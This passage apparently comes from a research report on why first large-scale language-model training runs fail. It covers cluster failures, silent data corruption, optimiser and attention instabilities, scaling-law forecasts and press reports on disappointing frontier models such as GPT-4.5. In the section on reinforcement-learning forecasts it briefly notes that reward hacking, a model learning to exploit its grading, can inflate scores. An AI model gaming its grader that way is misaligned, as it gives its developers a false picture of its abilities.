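| Solar Open (Lablup) | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 39,100 | 23 minutes |
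| Alibaba Cloud (He and colleagues) | 128 | 1 to 7 a week | 3,100 to 21,500 | 2 to 13 minutes |

The figure for the later Meta job assumes eight GPUs per server, as in Llama 3's cluster. The Solar Open estimate is based on only 17 failures, so with sampling error alone, the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 40 minutes. The operators also define failure differently, which may explain part of the spread.

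Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as their record at 32,000 GPUs would imply. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment might explain some of the difference.

Recovery also gets slower as the cluster grows. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a full recovery took up to ten minutes. If a run loses ten minutes out of every 18, it trains for only 44% of the time. The share of time spent on new progress would be slightly lower, because the run would also have to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. The 32,000-GPU job trained for 95% to 97% of the time.

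Meta's remedy is to let the other copies of the model keep training while one recovers. In a short test on 98,000 GPUs, engineers split the machines into 12 groups and deliberately shut one down. The whole system stalled when the group failed and again when it rejoined, for a total of about three minutes. In each 18-minute cycle of failure and recovery, the run would train with all 12 groups for eight minutes and with 11 for seven, giving about 80% effective training time. This figure is a projection from one test, and Meta has not yet demonstrated it over a complete run.

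A team making its first attempt at a new scale can expect some problems that its small trials could not have revealed, because some faults appear only at full size. With 60 servers, the Solar Open team ran into a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests with two to four.

### Silent data corruption

Engineers usually notice these faults because the job stops or slows down. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden hardware defects, which cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use.

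The damage depends on which part of the number is wrong. Suppose a chip stores 0.5 in bfloat16. If the last bit flips, the number becomes about 0.504, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. If the top bit of the exponent flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Averaging that number over 128 groups still leaves more than 10³⁶, and every copy of the model receives the result. Wan and colleagues note that this averaging also makes the faulty machine hard to find, because the error has reached every copy by the time anyone looks.

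Silent corruption threatens the finished model more than a crash does, because the last checkpoint before a crash is normally still good. Every checkpoint saved after silent corruption begins may contain the damage, so reloading the latest one can bring the damaged model back. The team has to work out when the corruption began before it knows how far back to go.

Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 678 unexpected interruptions, 37 of which came from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than 10⁷, and the team found the server by working out which machine held that part of the model. Meta has since built a tool that repeats the same training steps on individual servers and compares the results to find servers that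 occasionally miscalculate.

Smaller errors may leave no such trace. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports experiments in which the pretraining loss stayed similar while the parameters drifted from their correct values. A normal loss curve therefore can't rule out corruption. The drift doesn't prove that the model got worse, though, since two healthy runs with different random seeds also end up with different parameters.

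Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that silent corruption from hardware faults could cause brief loss spikes and lasting changes in the parameters, so some spikes that teams blame on data or settings may be hardware errors. They watched for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest step when one appeared, which worked on models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

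In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the training of two similarly small models. The effect of faults that occurred while the model was making its predictions depended heavily on their location, and faults in the calculation that decides which other tokens to pay attention to caused lasting harm. Protecting the vulnerable steps kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both studies used models hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3's largest, so the added running time and the benefit of protection could differ at full scale.

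Silent data corruption interrupted Llama 3's training run six times in 54 days, or once every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), another study of these faults, cites a Google estimate of one event every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. The Llama 3 count leaves out any errors that nobody noticed, so the true number could be higher.

### When a delay becomes a failure

If a training run makes more progress between failures than it loses to them, interruptions only delay its completion. Llama 3's 54 days at 90% effective time contained about 49 days of useful training. At the 44% effective time that Meta calculates for 100,000 GPUs, the same useful training would take 110 days.

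A delay like that can turn into a failure if the developers have the machines for only a fixed period, as GLM-130B's team did. A company that owns its cluster can usually wait and pay the extra cost.

Cluster failure records don't show how likely a first attempt is to fail. A perfectly reliable cluster can still train a useless model if the settings are bad or the code has a bug. It can also train a capable model with the wrong goals.

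The published effective-time figures are probably also higher than is typical for the industry, since most come from papers that present a new recovery system and report on a long job chosen to show that it works. To estimate how often teams abandon first attempts, a cluster operator would have to link every job to its training run and record whether the team kept the model.

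## Experiments on why large runs become unstable

When a large run diverges on working hardware, the team can rarely tell why, because it usually changes several settings at once and can't afford a second run to compare. Researchers can train a small model dozens of times, changing one thing each time. These experiments show how divergence happens and which remedies work, but not how often it happens in practice, because the researchers mostly cause it on purpose.

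### Steps that are too large

In a model with a single parameter w and the loss kw²/2, the loss is lowest at w = 0, and the curvature k measures how steeply it rises on either side. The gradient is kw, so a training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηk)w. If k = 10 and η = 0.15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w settles at zero. If η = 0.25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w jumps across the minimum and lands further away, and the loss more than doubles. The border between the two cases is ηk = 2.

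In a larger model the curvature varies with the parameter values. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across that valley is w₁² + w₂². At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the curvature is 2, so any learning rate below 1 is stable. At w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.25 it is about 16, and the limit falls to about 0.125. Parameters that bounce around where the curvature is high may land where it is lower and settle there, in which case the loss spikes and then recovers. The paper does not establish whether the spikes in large runs happen this way.

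Many teams use the optimizer Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of how large its gradients have recently been. If the gradients shrink for a while, the average falls and the steps grow, until one of them is too large. A setting called β₂ controls how quickly old values lose weight in the average. They lose half their weight in about 690 steps at β₂ = 0.999, and in about 14 at 0.95. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that the average fell before all seven loss spikes in a 10-million-parameter model, and that lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

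*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that the obvious fix, a much lower learning rate, prevented spikes in a chemistry model but slowed training and left the final loss higher. The team instead lowered β₂ and moved the normalisation layers.

### Attention scores that keep growing

Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, in which attention lets the model draw on other tokens in the text. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Attention then combines them:

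Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant one token is to another. The softmax computes e^score for each token and divides it by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose a token has scores of 1, 0 and −1 for three other tokens, and training then doubles all the queries and keys. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the scores are multiplied by four, to 4, 0 and −4.

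| Growth of queries and keys | Scores | Weights | Slope for the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.22 |
| 2 times | 4, 0, −4 | 98%, 2%, 0.03% | 0.018 |
| 10 times | 100, 0, −100 | 100%, 0%, 0% (almost exactly) | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The last column shows how much the top weight changes when its score changes slightly. In the third row, the softmax has saturated, so the model attends to only one token and the gradient that might correct this choice is almost zero.

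Growth can feed on itself. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on an alternative form of attention, explains that when a token helps to reduce the loss, training enlarges its key, and large keys in turn cause the matching queries to grow. Larger queries and keys also make each training step more violent. As Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, show, the change in the scores after one step is roughly

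(Q ΔKᵀ + ΔQ Kᵀ)/√d,

so a small change to the keys has a large effect if the queries are large. A learning rate that was safe at the start of a run can therefore become too high later, though nobody has touched it.

Large scores don't always indicate a problem. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model that works normally.

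### Rounding errors that build up

Low-precision arithmetic can also make a harmless change destructive. At its last layer, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but it can in bfloat16 because of rounding. For example, if two tokens have logits of 0.9 and 0, the first is about 2.5 times as likely as the second. After adding 300 to both, the logits should be 300.9 and 300. But bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so 300.9 is rounded to 300 and the two tokens become equally likely.

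*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this effect can ruin a run. The researchers trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens at a very high learning rate and varied only the precision of the last layer. The runs with the lowest precision failed first, those with the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and those with full 32-bit precision stayed stable with all five random seeds. The logits grew in the stable runs too, so growth alone didn't cause the failures.

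One remedy is z-loss, which Google introduced when it trained PaLM. It adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of e^logit over all tokens in the vocabulary. Shifting every logit by 300 would add about 9 to the loss, far more than a typical prediction error, so training pushes the logits back. Z-loss prevented the failure in the small models, as did two other ways of stopping the drift.

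*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a similar problem inside attention. A 450-million-parameter model trained normally for 25 billion tokens, then its gradients grew a thousandfold. Its final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention, and the software never produced an invalid number that would have set off an alarm. Failures like these are particularly bad for a first attempt because they can occur after the team has spent half its budget.

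### Whether bad data causes the spikes

Google's PaLM team tested whether loss spikes came from a few corrupted documents, which it could have deleted. It replayed the data that had preceded a spike, starting from a different checkpoint. According to Chen and colleagues, the spikes did not recur with the model in this slightly different state, so the data alone could not have caused them.

Even so, skipping batches got PaLM past its spikes, which numbered about 20 according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training efficiency. A skip can work even if nothing is wrong with the batch, because it changes the path the parameters take. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a Chinese model with about 300 billion parameters, describes a variant in which the software skips the update and mixes the same data back into later batches. This reduced the damage from spikes, which fits the replay result.

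Skipping batches worked less well for Chen and colleagues. In a 162-million-parameter model, it only delayed the next spike. The worst prediction during one spike came when the model had to complete the word "Commandery". Its loss on that token was 610, when giving every token equal probability would have produced a loss of about 11. Replacing one earlier token with a comma cut the loss to 12.7. No filter could have identified that text as dangerous beforehand. They trained their models at unusually high learning rates, though, and the models may have been closer to instability than PaLM was, in which case skipping a batch would have delayed the next spike for less time.

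### Reproducing large failures in small models

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers could study these failures without a large cluster. They trained transformers with a few million to 1.2 billion parameters, and a few with 4.8 billion, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At high learning rates, small models failed in two ways that other teams had seen only in large ones: the attention scores grew until the loss diverged, or the output logits drifted far from zero. Remedies used in the large runs also worked in the small ones.

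Without such a remedy for attention, training began to fail at lower learning rates as the models grew. This explains how a learning rate can work in every small trial and then fail in the full run.

The team also tried to predict a failure. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had diverged, so the researchers plotted the score after 2,000 steps against model size and extended the curve. It suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged with a score close to the forecast. This is good evidence that some first attempts fail for foreseeable reasons. But it was one prediction about a known fault, and the researchers had deliberately left out the known remedy. They also studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes.

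A second extrapolation revealed a poorly documented problem. Gradients shrink as models grow, and at the largest size they were close to ε, a tiny constant (10⁻⁸ by default) that Adam adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When gradients are that small, ε dominates the denominator and the updates become too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model. A team that kept the default might end up with a worse model without ever seeing a loss spike.

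### Normalising and clipping

The most common remedy for growing attention scores is query-key normalisation, or QK norm, which rescales every query and key to a fixed size before multiplying them. If each query has 64 numbers, no score can then exceed √64 = 8, however large the underlying parameters become. Many versions also multiply the result by learned factors, which can let scores rise somewhat above this limit. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), on a model for tables of data, reports that these factors kept growing while the loss looked almost flat. The team removed the factors before release.

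After each training step, QK clip compares the largest attention score, S, with a limit, τ. If S is larger, it multiplies the query and key parameters by √(τ/S). With a limit of 100 and a score of 400, it halves both, which brings the score back to 100. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI used this method for Kimi K2.

Anson and Aitchison compared QK norm, QK clip and their own method on models with about a billion parameters. Their method lowers the learning rate of the queries as the keys grow, and vice versa. At a learning rate of 0.0003, all three did about equally well. At 0.03, QK clip failed to keep training stable, but the other two succeeded. QK norm gave the best results overall, but it is awkward to combine with a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek introduced. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes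 a way to combine them, which produced fewer large gradient spikes than QK clip in a 400-million-parameter model.

Kimi K2's report of a run without spikes is consistent with this. The comparison shows which method fails first under stress, and a run at an ordinary learning rate may never reach the point of failure.

A remedy can also rescue a run that has already begun to fail. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) applied QK clip after low-precision attention had started to collapse, and the loss returned to within 0.01 of a healthy run's, while an alternative fix left it more than 4.6 higher. Normalisation makes training safer but may reduce quality somewhat. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) argues that the sizes of queries and keys carry useful information, and reports that a method that preserves this information gave a lower loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

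### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Stability is one thing a team wants to know before it commits its budget. It also wants to know how good the model will be. The usual forecast assumes that the loss follows a power law,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computing used for training, b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of computing can remove.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three trial runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing and reach losses of 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by half as much. If the gain keeps halving with each hundredfold increase, the remaining gains are 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 0.5. The floor c is therefore 1.5, and the fitted curve is about 2C^(−0.15) + 1.5. For a run with 10,000 times the computing of the largest trial, which is two more hundredfold steps, the forecast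 is 2.0 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 1.625.

If the middle trial had come out at 2.52, a shift of 0.02, the forecast would have moved by more than twice as much, to about 1.58. This assumes the curve has the right shape.

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted this formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It predicted the final loss shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and the actual loss matched closely. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The company also used models with a thousandth of the computing to predict how many of a selected set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve.

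The report limits the law to "properly-trained" models. The forecast gives the loss if training goes properly, but little indication of whether it will. Test scores are harder to forecast than the loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this difficulty on multiple-choice tests to the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, it gets the question right when the most probable wrong answer has 35% and wrong when that answer has 45%, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

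### Whether GPT-4 was a first attempt

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes the training run as "unprecedentedly stable", at least by the company's own standards, but it was not the first run on that training system. OpenAI had rebuilt the whole system over the previous two years, and a year earlier it had trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run", which led the engineers to find and fix some bugs.

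GPT-4 was probably OpenAI's first attempt at that scale, since the company presents it as a step up in size, but it was the second model trained on its system. The first was GPT-3.5, whose run had bugs but still produced a model that OpenAI used, much as GPT-3's had. So GPT-4's smooth run is better evidence that a full rehearsal helps than of how likely a team is to succeed without one. OpenAI also calls GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict, so either its earlier forecasts were inaccurate or it made none. Companies also have more reason to announce forecasts that came true than ones that didn't.

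### What small runs miss

Small experiments probably remove most of the risk from instabilities researchers have already seen. They are less useful against new ones, because researchers usually learn what to test for when a large run goes wrong.

Several recent failures involve mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run with 80 billion parameters. The team chose its learning rate with a scaling law fitted to smaller models, and the loss spiked as the experts' outputs grew. None of the smaller models had shown this problem. A model with the full width but fewer layers reproduced it, so the team could test remedies with less compute. They chose a version of z-loss applied to the experts' outputs.

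The problems a team finds in trials therefore depend on how it shrinks its model. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding layers made training more sensitive to the learning rate than adding width did. That would favour deep, narrow trial models, but trials with those models would not have revealed the AliceAI problem.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports loss spikes in training models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The team traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Two fixes worked, though the team says it doesn't fully understand why. One limited certain values to between −10 and 10. The other used a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose the experts, and the software switched this fix on only after a spike.

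Small trial models can also miss a fault because they are trained too briefly. Anson and Aitchison's runs covered about a billion tokens each, but the attention failure in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* began after 25 billion. Other faults arise only when layers are split across several GPUs, so a trial model that fits on one GPU could not have exposed SmolLM3's random-seed bug.

Better monitoring helps somewhat, but some signals are weak. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, found that the size of the gradient gave little warning of a spike. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that experts could stop working while the router's statistics still looked normal. That team used more detailed measurements and finished its run with a single spike.

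### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has forecasts too, though they reach less far. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because progress is too irregular then, so a team has to use that many GPU-hours on the run itself before it can forecast anything.

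*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model and extended them to step 350. This extrapolated by less than a factor of two, whereas the prediction of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. The ceiling A is the hardest part of the curve to estimate early, because there is little evidence of where a run will level off while it is still climbing steadily.

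Both papers forecast scores, but reward hacking can also raise scores. The first paper measures them on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a run in which the model learned to exploit the grading could appear to be ahead of the forecast.

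## Reports of frontier models that fell short

A training run can reach its forecast loss and still disappoint the company that paid for it. Since 2023, journalists and analysts have described at least six models that may have disappointed the leading AI developers that trained them, but no developer has published a training log for its model. A developer's own statement is good evidence of what it released but weaker evidence of how satisfied it was. Named employees add detail but still speak for their employer. Anonymous sources can describe a failure more freely, but outsiders can't check how much of it they saw.

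OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the only one of the six with substantial evidence of all three kinds.

### GPT-4.5 and the summation bug

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called Orion internally, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model and its best for chat. After the launch, three of the staff who built it discussed the training run in a video. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes the video in automated notes with quotations.

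The project began about two years before the launch, when the team knew a large new cluster was coming. The goal was a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. The team prepared for about a year before training, with trial runs to reduce the risk. The whole project took hundreds of people. They also had to spread the training over several clusters, which their earlier system couldn't do.

Even so, the run started with known problems. "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues," one staff member said, explaining that fixing them all first would delay the run too long. Hardware failures were frequent at first because the machines were a new generation, but they became much rarer as the engineers grew familiar with them.

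The best-documented fault was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library that most AI developers use. OpenAI ran most operations with its own code and fell back on PyTorch only in unusual cases. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the resulting crashes came once every hundred or every thousand steps, which made them easy to dismiss.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had several open bugs with different symptoms and voted on the most likely cause. The bug was in PyTorch's summation function, which had received the fewest votes. An engineer noticed that OpenAI's run used a path through the PyTorch code that few others would reach, and fixing the bug cleared up all the symptoms. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug also caused wrong results without any error message. It isn't clear how much those results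 affected the model.

Counting symptoms would have made this one fault look like several. Smaller trial runs could also easily have missed it. If the chance of a crash is proportional to the number of GPUs, a bug that stops the full run every 1,000 steps would stop a trial on a hundredth of the GPUs about every 100,000 steps, and most trials end before then.

OpenAI's staff also changed GPT-4.5's training while it was under way, and some of the changes helped more than expected. If the changes were repairs, the run counts as "completed after rollbacks or changes" under this report's sorting rule. It is less clear whether the run was a first attempt.

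### Reports of abandoned runs

OpenAI dropped at least one model before GPT-4.5. Victor and Holmes report in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that engineers started on a model called Arrakis in late 2022. It would have let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply than with GPT-4, but the company scrapped the launch by mid-2023.

The Wall Street Journal's version, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) reproduces, instead describes Arrakis as a training run that began in mid-2023 and doubled as a test of a new design for Orion. Training was so slow that a larger run would have taken far too long and cost far too much. This counts as a failed first attempt only if Arrakis was a product, because a test that cheaply exposes a bad design has done its job.

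*The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) put the cost of a large Orion run at about half a billion dollars and said the project had missed its expected date of mid-2024. According to Kahn's (2025) summary in *The $19.6 billion pivot*, OpenAI carried out at least two such runs, each lasting several months, and the results fell short of its researchers' hopes. One of these runs may have been Arrakis.

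In a November 2024 Bloomberg report, republished by TechCentral, two anonymous sources said that OpenAI had finished a first round of training its Orion model in September and that the model had missed the company's target. It did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, and seemed a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. The sources blamed the coding results partly on a shortage of code to train on.

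On the day of the launch, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen whether OpenAI had needed to stop and start the run. Chen didn't deny it, and said that the company often stops its runs, investigates and restarts them, as it did with GPT-4 and its reasoning models. OpenAI had called GPT-4's run "unprecedentedly stable", so a run that a developer considers stable may still have had planned stops and repairs.

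Chen didn't say whether "restart" meant resuming from a checkpoint or throwing the parameters away, and the public evidence fits either reading. If OpenAI discarded a full-size Orion run, the first attempt counts as "abandoned and restarted", but if it resumed the same run each time, the first attempt counts as having succeeded after changes.

### Whether GPT-4.5 was on trend

Chen's main claim was that GPT-4.5 showed no loss of returns from scale. Its performance matched what OpenAI had projected from earlier models. He said the company chose the name on the same basis. A full step in the GPT numbering has usually meant about a hundred times as much computing, so a tenfold increase is half a step.

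Outside estimates support the tenfold figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that GPT-4 used about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate that the newer H100 is about three times as good. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Taking the geometric mean of each of Epoch's ranges gives

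GPT-4: 25,000 × 95 ≈ 2.4 million A100-days

GPT-4.5: 63,000 × 122 × 3 ≈ 23 million A100-days

The ratio is about ten. Combining the low ends of Epoch's ranges gives a ratio of 5, and combining the high ends gives 21, so even the high estimate is far below a hundred.

Two former employees nevertheless told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. In a footnote to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI also calls GPT-4.5 a likely attempt at GPT-5. The computing estimate describes the run OpenAI carried out, but the company may have planned a larger one.

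Both accounts could be true, because a model can follow the trend exactly and still disappoint people who expected a larger improvement. On the invented loss curve from the previous section, ten times the compute lowers the loss from 2.0 to about 1.85, and a hundred times lowers it to 1.75. A tenfold increase would therefore give about 60% of the improvement from a hundredfold increase, which is what people associate with a new GPT number.

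Users had mixed opinions of GPT-4.5. Chen said that people preferred it to GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model, about 60% of the time for everyday use and nearly 70% for professional work. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports large gains on general-knowledge tests but only slight gains on some others. Early users found the model worse at mathematics and coding than several reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It also cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o.

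OpenAI seemed unsure how to describe GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) called it the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. The card also said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI deleted that line hours later. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from its rival Anthropic and had regarded this as a disaster, though he was guessing from outside the company.

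The better explanation for the disappointment is that a cheaper method appeared while OpenAI was working on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques, which came into use around September 2024, let developers cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough average, and the saving varies a lot between tests. A run that began in May 2024, as Epoch thinks GPT-4.5's probably did, could therefore go to plan and still be poor value by the time it finished.

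GPT-4.5 is therefore at most a mild case of an incompetent outcome, since it worked and OpenAI sold it. There is no sign of a misaligned outcome either, as OpenAI reported in the system card that it found no significant increase in safety risk over earlier models. Whether GPT-4.5 counts as a failure depends on what OpenAI intended, and only anonymous sources have described a more ambitious plan.

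### Claude 3.5 Opus as an unreleased teacher

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus is a clearer example of a case that can be seen as either a failure or a sensible decision. Anthropic had said it would release the model in 2024, then removed that statement from its website. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the model did better on tests than the previous Opus, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said at the time that the company still planned to release it, but he gave no date.

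SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI to investors, argues in *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) that journalists misread the supposed failures of Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus. By its account, Anthropic finished Opus, which performed as well as expected for its size, and then used it to write training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet improved a great deal without becoming much more expensive to run, so Anthropic had little reason to sell the costlier Opus.

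If this is right, the run doesn't count as "completed but not used", because Anthropic built on the result. Bloomberg's source said the gains were too small for the cost, and SemiAnalysis similarly said that selling the model made no economic sense. The two accounts disagree only about whether the model matched its forecast. Neither gives a number, and SemiAnalysis doesn't say how it knows.

Patel and colleagues also cite companies' enormous spending on data centres as a sign that executives still believed in scaling. This is weak evidence about any particular run, because companies also need data centres to serve customers and train reasoning models, and executives can be wrong.

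### OpenAI's pretraining since GPT-4o

SemiAnalysis sounded less reassuring a year later. In *TPUv7*, an article about Google's TPU chips, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last new frontier model for which OpenAI had both finished a "successful" pretraining run at full scale and deployed the result widely. People often repeat this as a claim that every OpenAI pretraining run had failed for 18 months.

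The article doesn't define "successful". OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 and released it after May 2024, so the claim is true only if the model fails one of the other conditions, presumably the one about broad deployment. OpenAI offered it first to customers paying $200 a month. Because the model cost so much to run, OpenAI was unsure from the start whether to keep it available to outside developers. By this standard, a training run can count as unsuccessful because the resulting model is too expensive to run, even if training went perfectly.

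GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to put more post-training into a smaller model because that was quicker and gave better returns. So the lack of a larger pretrained model at that point was partly a strategic choice. The article also uses the claim to show how well Google's chips had done, though it gives no evidence that OpenAI's chips were the problem.

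The claim is now out of date, since SemiAnalysis itself no longer describes OpenAI as stuck. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) repeats a SemiAnalysis note from July 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The release alone doesn't prove that a new full-scale pretraining run succeeded, because GPT-5 had shown how much a developer can gain from post-training.

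### Behemoth, R2 and Gemini 3.5 Pro

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while the model was still training. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Epoch AI counts Behemoth among the models that used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best competitors on standard tests. This suggests Behemoth was weak for its size, but doesn't show whether the problem was the data, the design or the training itself.

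Behemoth may still have been useful, since Meta said it had used the model to help train the smaller Llama 4 Maverick, much as SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Opus. Meta doesn't appear to have released Behemoth before moving to a new model family, Muse, in 2026.

DeepSeek's R2 looks more like a broken outcome. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing anonymous sources, that the Chinese company had tried to train this reasoning model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to NVIDIA's chips for training, which delayed the launch. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek abandoned a first attempt on unfamiliar hardware, as happened with two of Argonne's runs. The Information had earlier reported that the launch was delayed because DeepSeek's chief executive wasn't satisfied with the model's performance. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026.

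The evidence on Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is thinner. Kan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Google had silently cancelled it. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had cited "industry chatter" that the model was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous year. They blame the departure of many of Google's reinforcement-learning researchers and the company's decision to sell so much computing power to competitors, but don't describe a failed run. Google may have finished a mediocre model, or stopped before finishing one.

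They also gave Google practically no chance of regaining the lead. In the past, reports of trouble at Google have been a poor guide to its later performance. In November 2024, three anonymous sources told Bloomberg that a forthcoming Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, but a year later SemiAnalysis considered Gemini 3 one of the two best models in the world. At the end of September 2026, Google announced another frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access.

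| Model | Developer or named staff | Anonymous or outside reports | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, OpenAI | No statement | Too slow to train at full size; launch scrapped | Abandoned, unless it was a trial |
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | Bugs and mid-run changes, but gains on trend | At least two large runs; results below hopes | Completed after changes, possibly after an abandoned run |
| Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic | Release planned, no date | Too little gain for its cost, or a good model used as a teacher | Completed and perhaps built on |
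| Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta | Announced during training; used as a teacher | Postponed because of weak gains | Weak for its size, cause unknown |
| R2, DeepSeek | No statement | Training failed on Huawei's chips | Abandoned and restarted, if the report is right |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google | No announcement of a cancellation | Cancelled; about a year behind its rivals | Unknown |

Most of these cases look like incompetent outcomes, whereas all four abandoned runs in the training logs were broken ones. The most likely reason is that these reports come from journalists, whose sources tend to mention a product that is late or no better than its competitors more often than a diverging loss. Both kinds of failure may be common everywhere.

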